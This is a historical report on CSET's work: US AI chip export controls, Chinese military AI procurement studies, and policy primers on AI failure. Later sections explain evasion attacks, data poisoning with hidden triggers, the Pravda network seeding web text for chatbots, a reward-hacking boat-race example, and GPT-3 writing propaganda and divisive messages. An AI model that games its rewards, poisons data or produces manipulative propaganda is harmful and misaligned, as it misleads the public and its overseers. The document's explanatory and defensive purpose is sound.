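The A100 was therefore 4 per cent over the first limit. Its connections ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. Officials probably set the limits with this chip in mind.

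The second limit was meant to spare ordinary products. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A games console needs fast calculation but doesn't need to exchange data with thousands of others. Under this limit, China could still buy powerful chips for single machines.

The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only the connection speed. For China, it made a version of the A100, called the A800, with connections of 400 gigabytes per second, and a version of the H100, called the H800, with connections of 300. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 and still scored 4,992 on the first test, but its connections were below the second limit, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls, concludes that officials put too much weight on connection speed and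 underestimated how much a buyer could do with a larger number of weaker chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. It dropped the connection test, and the A800's 4,992 was then enough by itself to require a licence. Officials also added a test of performance density, meaning performance divided by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes an official who explained that this was to stop firms from stringing together small chips that each fell under the main limit. (CSIS describes the limit as falling from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applied only to chips that were dense as well.)

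The revision also covered the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Allen had warned of that gap in October 2022, giving the example of Chinese cloud companies that might buy more chips than their data centres abroad needed and smuggle the rest home.

Companies had complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. It told critics who had wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. According to CSIS, they had been buying far more equipment than they needed even before the rule.

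### How much of this was CSET's doing?

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and NSCAI were "the two most influential" institutions outside government in thinking through the possible policies. The two were not fully separate, since Matheny was a member of the commission while he ran CSET. NSCAI had recommended export controls on China in its 2021 final report. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the Commerce Department's briefing for companies on the rule, quoted the commission's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", one with both civilian and military uses. The quotation shows that officials found the report useful for justifying the policy, but it is weaker evidence of where the details came from.

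The rule restricted equipment for factories making logic chips, which perform calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. That threshold looks like a direct borrowing from Khan, who had defined state-of-the-art AI chips as 16 nanometres or smaller, but an engineer who had never heard of CSET might have chosen the same one, because chipmakers moved from flat to three-dimensional transistors at about that size.

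The evidence about people is stronger. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official said that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and that he and his colleagues had stretched the existing law as far as it would go. He could not have started so quickly if he had first needed to learn the subject.

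In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that the easiest thing to explain to people was that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. He added that this was true, though not on a scale that export controls would much affect. The published reasons for the rule do focus on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

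When he gave the interview, Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that supports the controls, and language models were already widely known. His account is still believable, because Buchanan had used GPT-3 as his main example of modern AI in a CSET paper of August 2020. If it is right, the White House had language models in mind when it made its most important decision about AI, almost two months before ChatGPT was released.

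Other officials gave straightforwardly military reasons. Estevez, who had spent his career in the Defense Department, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026) that the purpose was to preserve an American military advantage, and compared good chips with good radar. He also saw "a continuity of action" from the first Trump administration, which had pressed the Dutch to stop the sale of ASML's most advanced machines. In 2015 the Obama administration had stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. According to Allen, this failure of controls aimed only at the military persuaded officials to cut off the whole country.

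Any administration in 2021 would have faced these pressures, and tighter limits on chipmaking tools were likely with or without CSET. The ban on AI chips, with limits designed for data centres, seems less likely to have come as early as October 2022 without a few officials who had already come to believe at CSET and NSCAI that computing power would decide who led in AI. The reports may have mattered more for preparing the people who wrote them than for informing other officials.

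Some officials in the government opposed the group's view. Before the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to a person who spoke to The Wire China. The White House and the other three departments rejected the idea. Raimondo favoured much of the rest of the revision, including its wider geographical reach, and pressed the allies hard to match it.

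Outside critics argued that the United States might have had more leverage if it had waited, because the computing power needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months. Rasser and Wolf replied that the leverage might shrink, because researchers had every reason to find methods that needed less computing power. CSET's Lohn and Musser had reasoned similarly, but demand for chips has kept growing since. The better argument for acting in 2022 was that the H100 was about to go on sale.

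### Did the controls work?

In December 2024 Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". She had run the department in charge of the controls for almost four years, so opponents could easily cite the remark against them. Estevez agreed with her. His explanation is that China will spend whatever it takes to get around the controls, some of that spending will succeed, and a control is useless once China can make an equally good product. On this view the controls delay China, and their value depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

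There was soon evidence that the delay might be short. In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC did not have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older ones and printed each fine pattern in several simpler exposures, as TSMC had once done. Khan's forecast that a concerted effort could hold China back for at least a decade was never fairly tested, because the effort began only in October 2022, when SMIC was already mass-producing at 14 nm. But Khan had overestimated how much having only older machines would limit China.

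Smuggling was another way around the controls. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of chips being diverted. Estevez accepts that smuggling happens but doubts it can supply as many chips as developers need. He worries more about Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres, which the controls allow.

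Legal sales also continued. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

The case for the controls rests mainly on how few advanced chips China can make. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, disagreed, and criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put China's best chips about five years behind the top of the market, and Estevez said in 2026 that they still had not caught up. Chinese developers had to link larger numbers of weaker chips, which cost more and used more electricity.

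China's AI models have stayed much closer to America's than its chips have. Estevez says he never expected a huge gap, because China has excellent engineers and plenty of money. Chhabra thinks the useful question is where China would be if it also had the chips. Nobody can answer that with confidence. The evidence that the controls limited China's supply of good chips is considerably stronger than the evidence that they held back its models by any particular number of years.

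### Chip sales since 2025

The second Trump administration inherited the controls and increasingly treated them as something to trade. By then, CSET's researchers were mostly arguing from outside government. In January 2025 Helen Toner, then the centre's director of strategy, said that lifting the ban on an Nvidia AI chip would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). In August the administration reversed its own ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Biden's rules had allowed, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, speakers debated whether this amounted to a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

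The administration's January 2026 rule then went well past the old limits by allowing sales of the H200, which Estevez calls "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026) notes that its researcher Sam Bresnick commented on the reversal for WIRED. In 2025, Khan had objected to a proposal to allow sales of an even better chip, a slowed-down version of Nvidia's B300. He said Chinese firms could make up for the lower speed by buying more chips, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

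Many of the people who understood the policy had left the government, and one former official compared the result to "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In 2025 the White House closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had done much of the work on the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of its export policy and licensing staff.

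The Biden administration extended export controls to AI models themselves in January 2025, in its last days in office. Its "AI diffusion" rule mainly covered chip sales around the world, but it also required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the files private. Khan and Alexander Mann had thought AI software a poor target for controls because files are so easy to copy, and the rule exempted models whose files anyone could already download. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. A year later, Estevez told The Wire China that the rule was still on the books and that the Trump administration had only said it would not enforce it.

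## What did CSET's translations and monitoring show about AI in China?

China's government and armed forces publish a good deal about their plans for AI, nearly all of it in Chinese. CSET set up a translation team and a data team to make this material usable in Washington. According to CSET, Ben Murphy, who ran the translation team, had spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst and editor. The data team collected procurement notices, research papers, patents and investment records, which can show what Chinese institutions are doing as well as what they say they plan to do.

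Murphy's team translated documents on request for CSET's own analysts and for outsiders. It added a synopsis, a description of the source, and notes on difficult terms to each document. Sometimes it added more, as when China's science ministry named a group of AI experts and CSET annotated the list with public information about every member. CSET (2023) counted 510 translated documents by the end of that year, 192 of them free to read on its website. For projects that involved thousands of documents, analysts used Google's machine translation to get rough versions.

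CSET's published translations included five-year plans, Russia's AI strategy, and the AI regulations of Shanghai and Shenzhen. CSET often translated basic texts long after they were issued. Beijing issued *Made in China 2025*, its best-known industrial plan, in May 2015, and CSET translated it in March 2022.

### What the Chinese military bought in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the most ambitious of the procurement studies, came out in October 2021. It started with 66,207 notices that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. These included requests for bids, which show what a buyer wants, and contract announcements, which show what it ordered. About a quarter of the notices were marked confidential or secret and gave little detail.

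That left 18,354 public contracts for equipment ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the titles for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI. For example, the Chinese word for "learning" had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts were 1.9 per cent of the total.

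| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Most of the vehicles were aircraft, and the notices rarely made clear whether a drone could fly itself or needed a pilot on the ground. The orders for intelligence work included software to process foreign-language documents, from a supplier whose products ran on Nvidia chips. The few command systems that the researchers could find details about were mostly for helping officers make decisions, with no sign that they would replace the officers. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that the largest group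 of contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but that group ranked fourth in their own count.

CSET acknowledged that its definition of AI was broad. A Chinese supplier could call almost anything "intelligent", and one of the contracts CSET listed under electronic warfare was for a "power amplifier and smart pressurizer". The PLA's most important AI projects are also probably secret. The count could therefore include too much ordinary equipment and miss the systems that would matter most in a war.

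The estimate of spending is weaker than the count. Only 205 of the contracts stated a price, averaging $240,000 and totalling about $49 million over eight months. To estimate total spending, the researchers multiplied China's equipment budget, about $86 billion (41 per cent of the official $209 billion defence budget), by AI's 1.9 per cent share of contracts, which gave $1.6 billion a year. This assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts, but ships and missiles cost far more than the largest AI contract in the sample, which was worth $3 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues called $1.6 billion a floor because it left out secret projects and most research, but it could still be too high for the kind of purchase they had counted.

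CSET researchers also judged that China's military was spending about as much on AI as America's. They estimated Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, taking the upper figure from an earlier CSET estimate, and American spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion in 2020. But the American estimate leaves out another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion spent on unmanned and autonomous systems, which make up a third of the Chinese contracts. Including those systems raises the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, so China was probably spending less.

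The findings about suppliers are firmer because the notices name them. Of 273 suppliers, 166 were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees, and two-thirds of these had started since 2010. Only 22 of the 273 were on US government lists of companies subject to export or investment restrictions. One unlisted firm described its business as selling imported instruments, mainly American and Japanese, and had won a contract to supply sensors to a state-owned aerospace group that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company. Officials who restrict exports by naming companies could hardly keep up with hundreds of small firms like these.

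### Whose chips were in the equipment?

In 2022 CSET searched the same 66,000 records for chips. *Silicon Twist* identified 24 public contracts for 97 individual AI chips, a category that included graphics processors as well as programmable chips that have many other uses. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of the 97. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers.

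The 97 chips show that the PLA could get American designs through middlemen, but reveal very little about how many it had. The 24 public contracts included no Chinese chips, which fits the other evidence that China depended on foreign designs but doesn't prove that the PLA wasn't using any Chinese chips.

More importantly, probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence, from the United States or anyone else. None of the seven vendors was on an American control list, and CSET expected replacements to appear if Washington listed them. The PLA also bought finished systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips for civilian work. CSET therefore recommended controls on chips with certain technical characteristics, whoever the buyer was, and wanted Taiwan and South Korea to join. It advised against an embargo on all chips to China, because that would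 alienate partners and could damage the American chip industry.

The October 2022 export rule did set technical limits, but Biden had approved the policy before *Silicon Twist* appeared, so the brief supplied evidence for a decision he had already made.

### A national centre and a public website

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, thought the government ought to be doing this kind of work itself, on a much larger scale. Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, pointed out that the United States had carried out more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 and now did less than a third. More of what American officials needed to know was happening abroad. China had a staff of more than 60,000 following foreign science and technology through open sources, and the United States had no equivalent.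 (CSET's *Rise of Open-Source Intelligence Tests U.S. Spies* (2022) gives a later estimate by Hannas of 100,000.)

Chhabra and colleagues wanted the new centre to be independent, like the National Science Foundation, rather than part of the American intelligence agencies, which were the obvious home for it. They argued that the agencies prioritised secrets and treated public information as a mere aid to classified work. The law governing the agencies also made it hard to share findings with universities and companies, or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. Their precedent for the centre was the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media during the Cold War and has since closed.

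In 2021 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill for a federal translation centre focused on China, but it did not advance, according to The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*. Tarun Chhabra's move to the White House that year evidently helped chip controls more than it helped this proposal.

In 2022 CSET launched something smaller, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free website with private funding from the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy. It began with three tools. One maps the world's research papers by subject, another compares countries' AI research, patents and investment, and a third explains the chip supply chain. In 2023 CSET added Scout, which uses machine translation, language models and human reviewers to find and summarise Chinese writing on technology. The site now also has a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese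 technical terms. Officials can use these tools without commissioning a study, though someone still has to judge whether a rise in papers or patents means anything.

### Other translators, and the rules of April 2023

DigiChina put Chinese AI policy into English before CSET did. The project, which began at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford, translated China's national AI plan within weeks of its release in July 2017. It specialised in digital law and regulation and published comments from scholars alongside the texts.

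Jeffrey Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) at Oxford, for the research group that became GovAI. He compared China with the United States in hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and found China behind in all of them except access to data. On his index of overall AI potential, China scored 17 and the United States 33. The index's weights are debatable, but the scores gave readers reason to doubt claims that China was about to take the lead. The same year he started ChinAI, a newsletter that translates what Chinese researchers, journalists and businesspeople write for each other about AI. These writers often complain about weaknesses that official plans leave out. CSIS started a broader translation project, Interpret: China, in February 2022, with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation.

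These projects were useful when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. DigiChina published an English translation the next day, and Helen Toner of CSET was one of the translators. The draft required companies to register their algorithms under rules that had taken effect in 2022. Micah Musser of CSET had already written about those rules for Lawfare. An official in Washington or London could therefore quickly learn what the draft required and see that it extended an existing system.

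It is difficult to say how many officials read CSET's translations, because those who did had little reason to cite them. The influence of its procurement work is easier to trace. In testimony from February 2024, CNAS (2024) cited CSET's 343 contracts and listed the seven uses, while noting that public information about the AI systems the PLA had fielded was still sparse. By then the contracts were more than three years old. In November 2023, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), a report to Congress, concluded from "investment and procurement patterns" that the PLA wanted AI weapons to counter particular American advantages. Fedasiuk and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from the same kind of evidence, but that does not establish that the commission took it from them.

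### Did this work feed an arms race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talk of a race could be dangerous. Governments and companies that think they are in one may neglect safety, and their rivals may do the same. A centre that counts a rival's military purchases for a national security audience is an obvious target for this criticism. Analysts who search 66,000 Chinese military records for AI will find some, and their readers may not ask how it compares with everything else in the records.

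*Harnessed Lightning* gives the critics some support. Its summary calls the PLA's progress in buying AI "extraordinary" and its spending roughly equal to America's, claims stronger than the figures justify. But the paper also contains reasons for calm. Nearly all the contracts were small, some PLA officers had serious reservations about autonomous weapons, and the researchers doubted that underwater drones would soon change the balance at sea. They also warned that lack of trust between the two countries was creating a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other.

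CSET responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that people exaggerate more when they have less evidence. In an essay for Time, its researchers recalled the aluminium tubes that Iraq was said to want for enriching uranium. The tubes helped make the case for the 2003 invasion but turned out to be poor evidence. The researchers wrote that overestimating China could lead to wasteful spending and an escalating crisis.

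Toner and Ding used the argument in June 2023, when they and Jenny Xiao wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on American research and hardware, so fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI in the United States. Opponents of regulation were telling Congress the opposite at the time. The gap in models has since narrowed a great deal, but the article is good evidence that knowing more about China did not always make people more hawkish. The effect of the procurement studies is harder to defend in this way, because their evidence has mostly supported the case for restricting China.

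### Less access, and a return to the contracts

In March 2023, CSET learned that its access to CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, would change. Schneider and Zhang (2023) reported in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* that foreign researchers were also having trouble renewing subscriptions to Wind, which has economic data, and QiChaCha, which has company records. According to Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed American think tanks for the restrictions, because studies of cooperation between China's military and private organisations had alarmed senior Chinese officials. The newspaper named CSET and CNAS among the think tanks that produced such studies.

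Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* gives a more routine explanation, connecting the suspension at CNKI with a security review under new laws on sending data abroad, which had come fully into effect in September 2022. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) gives both causes, which are compatible, since the reports may have affected how strictly officials applied the laws. If so, CSET's practice of publishing its findings and methods led it and everyone else who studies China to lose some of their sources. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argued that the cut-off made both countries less safe, since each would know less about the other as hostility grew.

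The procurement notices remained accessible. In September 2025, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts, more than eight times as many as the 2021 study. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of having the armed forces draw on civilian technology. The new data qualified the earlier finding that small private firms dominated. Eleven of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Firms that reported no state ownership still made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers. CSET found that, as a group, they had won 764 contracts, more than either the state companies or the research institutions, but this averaged only about three per firm.

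In February 2026 CSET followed this with *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) promotes this research as a way to assess what China will do "before they do it". The requests show what the PLA wanted, but militaries often fail to get what they want.

Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, who worked on these studies, used the evidence to argue for tighter limits on chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It appeared in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss a package of bills on the subject. CSET says that the 2025 study informed congressional oversight of chip exports. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, disputes the repeated claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that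 the Chinese military is not interested in his company's products.

Other groups now use the same method. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covers Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million, often in large mixed orders. The number is again small, but export controls now cover these chips, and the buyers include the universities that CSET said in 2022 would be hard to reach.

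## What had policymakers been told about AI accidents, attacks and misuse?

By the end of 2021, officials could choose from a wide range of short introductions to how AI could go wrong. CSET had published many of them, for readers with no technical training. They covered accidents, in which a system fails by itself; attacks, in which somebody makes it fail; and misuse, in which it works well for someone who means harm.

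Work on misuse had started earlier, with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published in February 2018. The 26 authors included Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn, who later wrote for CSET, and Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones, such as tailored phishing emails, drone attacks and automated propaganda. They expected AI to let more people carry out attacks that had once taken skill or a large staff. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They mainly advised policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse when deciding what to study and publish.

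### How machine learning fails

Engineers can show that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but they cannot give a similar guarantee for a system that has learned from data. CSET opened a series of briefs on AI safety with this comparison in March 2021 and grouped the resulting problems into robustness, assurance and specification.

A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. CSET gave the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. If it was trained only on black-and-white pictures, it will probably still manage with colour ones, but it cannot recognise a fish if none of its training pictures showed one. The fish is an obvious case, but in practice people often can't predict which inputs will be unfamiliar to the program.

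Assurance means that people can analyse and understand what a system is doing. Much of it depends on interpretability, the study of why a model gives the answers it does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) starts with a simple model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each by a parameter, and anybody can compare the two parameters to see which counts for more. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, has millions or billions of parameters, and each affects the answer only in combination with many others. Rudner and Toner thought the popular phrase "black box" was misleading, because researchers can read every number in the model, even though they can't easily connect the numbers with anything a person would recognise as a reason.

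One partial remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer. A map in the brief showed that a model had identified a sailboat partly from the sea in the picture, but it couldn't show how the model would classify a sailboat on a trailer. Rudner and Toner advised using simpler models wherever possible.

Specification is the job of telling a system what its designers want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about a program playing a boat-racing video game. The program was rewarded for points, and it learned to earn the most by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, without finishing the race. In their December 2021 brief, Rudner and Toner distinguished what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. Amazon wanted a tool that rated strong job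 applicants highly, but its engineers trained the tool on the CVs of people the company had already hired, and it learned to mark down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

The brief also described ways to reduce the problem, including learning from human feedback. In one experiment, people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one. OpenAI later used human feedback to train ChatGPT, so an official who had read the brief would have known roughly how the company made a text predictor behave like an assistant, and that the method came with no guarantees.

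### Accidents, imagined and real

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) used the same three categories, which they credited to DeepMind's safety team, and illustrated them with invented disasters. In one example, a power company suffers two blackouts. The first happens when an engineer at the grid operator accidentally releases test data showing a huge surplus of electricity, and the company's software shuts down several plants within seconds. This is a failure of robustness. The company then trains the software to discard obviously wrong data. A year later, during a heat wave, the software drives the turbines past their physical limits to profit from high prices, because its instructions did not account for wear and tear. This is a failure of specification, which better data would not have prevented.

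The example for assurance is hypothetical software that directs New York's ambulances. After working very well for two months, it starts sending every ambulance to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

Arnold and Toner based most of these stories on real events. In one, driverless taxis brake for Bruce Springsteen's face on the side of a bus. They got the idea partly from a 2018 case in which a face in a bus advertisement fooled a Chinese system. That case is number 36 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in November 2020 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found. Anyone can submit a case, and most of the evidence comes from the press. The database shows that AI accidents are common enough to take seriously, but not how often AI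 systems fail, because nobody counts the unreported failures or the times when a system worked.

The brief listed five conditions that make severe accidents more likely. Competitors may be rushing, the surrounding system may be too complex to follow, it may act faster than people can intervene, and its users may be untrained or bored. The fifth condition, which applied best to 2023, is that many organisations use copies of one model, so a single flaw can cause harm in all of them at once. Arnold and Toner had a fleet of self-driving cars in mind, but this applies even better to a handful of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

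Their recommendations were modest and quite specific:

- The government should collect reports of accidents and near misses, as the United States does for aviation. It could offer companies confidentiality in return, or make some reports compulsory.
- It should pay for research on AI safety, which got almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI each year.
- Congress should fund a National AI Testbed, a shared platform of data and software for testing AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would build it.
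- The United States should work with allies on accident risks, and possibly with China, which faces the same ones.

The second recommendation made some progress. By 2023 the National Science Foundation had a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), the programme explicitly excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded separately.

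### Fooling a model and poisoning its data

CSET, too, covered accidents and attacks in separate series, with mostly different authors. Its CyberAI project covered attacks, beginning with Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers. The primer's basic point is that an attacker can often defeat a machine-learning system by controlling its inputs, without breaking into the computer it runs on.

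The simplest method is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it. Researchers had already made leading vision systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. A person would still see a stop sign, but the stickers disturb patterns that the model relies on and people don't notice.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to a training set and labels them as speed-limit signs, the finished model may pass every normal test and still misread any stop sign that has a yellow square. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) explained that this was a problem for the whole field because one corrupted file can end up in many products. Developers save a great deal of time by sharing public datasets, code and finished models.

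The NSCAI gave Congress the same warning. OODA Loop's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes its finding that companies and researchers had documented evasion, data poisoning, the copying of models and the use of ordinary software flaws against AI systems. Lohn still complained, in an article on CSET's website, that policymakers paid too little attention to the hacking of AI. Some people in defence were evidently listening, since CSET slides apparently made for a National Defense University seminar use his primer to teach the basics.

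In July 2022 CSET held a workshop to compare flaws in AI with flaws in other software. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), came out in April 2023, when many officials were thinking about the subject for the first time. One important difference is that a software company can usually patch a faulty line of code, but a model's weakness may be spread across millions of parameters, with no single line to correct.

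Data poisoning has become more of a practical concern since then. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, describes how the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, placed manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may collect such text for training. Lohn's briefs described this weakness correctly, but a chatbot that searches the web may now also find the text while answering a question, so an attacker no longer has to plant it before training ends.

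### Could GPT-3 write propaganda?

OpenAI gave CSET free access to GPT-3 before opening it to the public. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova spent six months testing it on six jobs that people do in disinformation campaigns. They usually worked with it as a team, with a person writing the instructions and choosing the best results. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, reports how it did:

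| Job | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on a theme such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a different slant | Fairly good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Easily copied the style; effect on believers unknown |
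| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race, religion and so on | Credible within minutes with a human editor; used racist stereotypes |
| Persuasion | Arguments on two questions of foreign policy | Changed some people's answers in a survey |

For the manipulation test, the team gave GPT-3 five Associated Press stories and told it to rewrite them to favor or oppose someone. It turned a report on the storming of the Capitol into "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported that readers found the rewritten stories less authentic than the originals.

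The persuasion test attracted the most attention. Americans read short messages for or against sanctions on China or withdrawal from Afghanistan, which GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected, and then gave their own opinion. After five messages against sanctions, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that people found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when they already agreed.

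Accounts of the survey differ on the numbers. Dunhill gives the sample as 1,171 people and Infosecurity Magazine as about 1,700. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) reports that readers were 50 per cent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions, which is well short of double. Even a 50 per cent increase is large for five short messages, but the survey measured opinions immediately afterwards, and Musser said nobody knew how long the effect would last. Most respondents had probably thought little about sanctions on China, and opinions on such a subject are easier to change than views on abortion or a presidential candidate.

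The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that headlines had confused what the system might do with how people were already using it. CSET had been more careful, calling automated propaganda plausible but not inevitable, and Musser told Breaking Defense that he could only guess whether anyone had begun to use it.

Later experiments supported the central finding. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) reported an experiment in which 697 people judged true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by GPT-3 and some by real users. GPT-3 was better than people at both informing and misleading. Another team's study, described in Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda.

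In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) also worked out what a large campaign would cost. The chips to run one copy of GPT-3 cost about $50 an hour. A post of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) took 1.5 seconds to write and cost two cents. A government would need 150 copies running constantly, at $65 million a year, to produce 1 per cent of the posts on a network with 850 million posts a day. It would also need about 350,000 accounts, if each posted once an hour.

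This calculation is the basis of the study's best advice. Platforms were unlikely to recognise GPT-3's posts by their wording, so CSET told them to look for the fake accounts. Because that advice did not depend on the quality of the text, it still made sense after ChatGPT made better text available to everyone for free.

The flood of persuasive AI propaganda that many people expected did not decide the 2024 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that other factors, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI. Mass persuasion is hard whoever writes the messages. But AI may be more persuasive in conversation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, from December 2025, describes experiments in three countries in which a brief chat with an AI moved potential voters towards the candidate they had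 liked less. The most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and the most misinformation. CSET had tested posts and articles but not conversation, which is how most people encountered AI in 2023.

### What was missing in 2023

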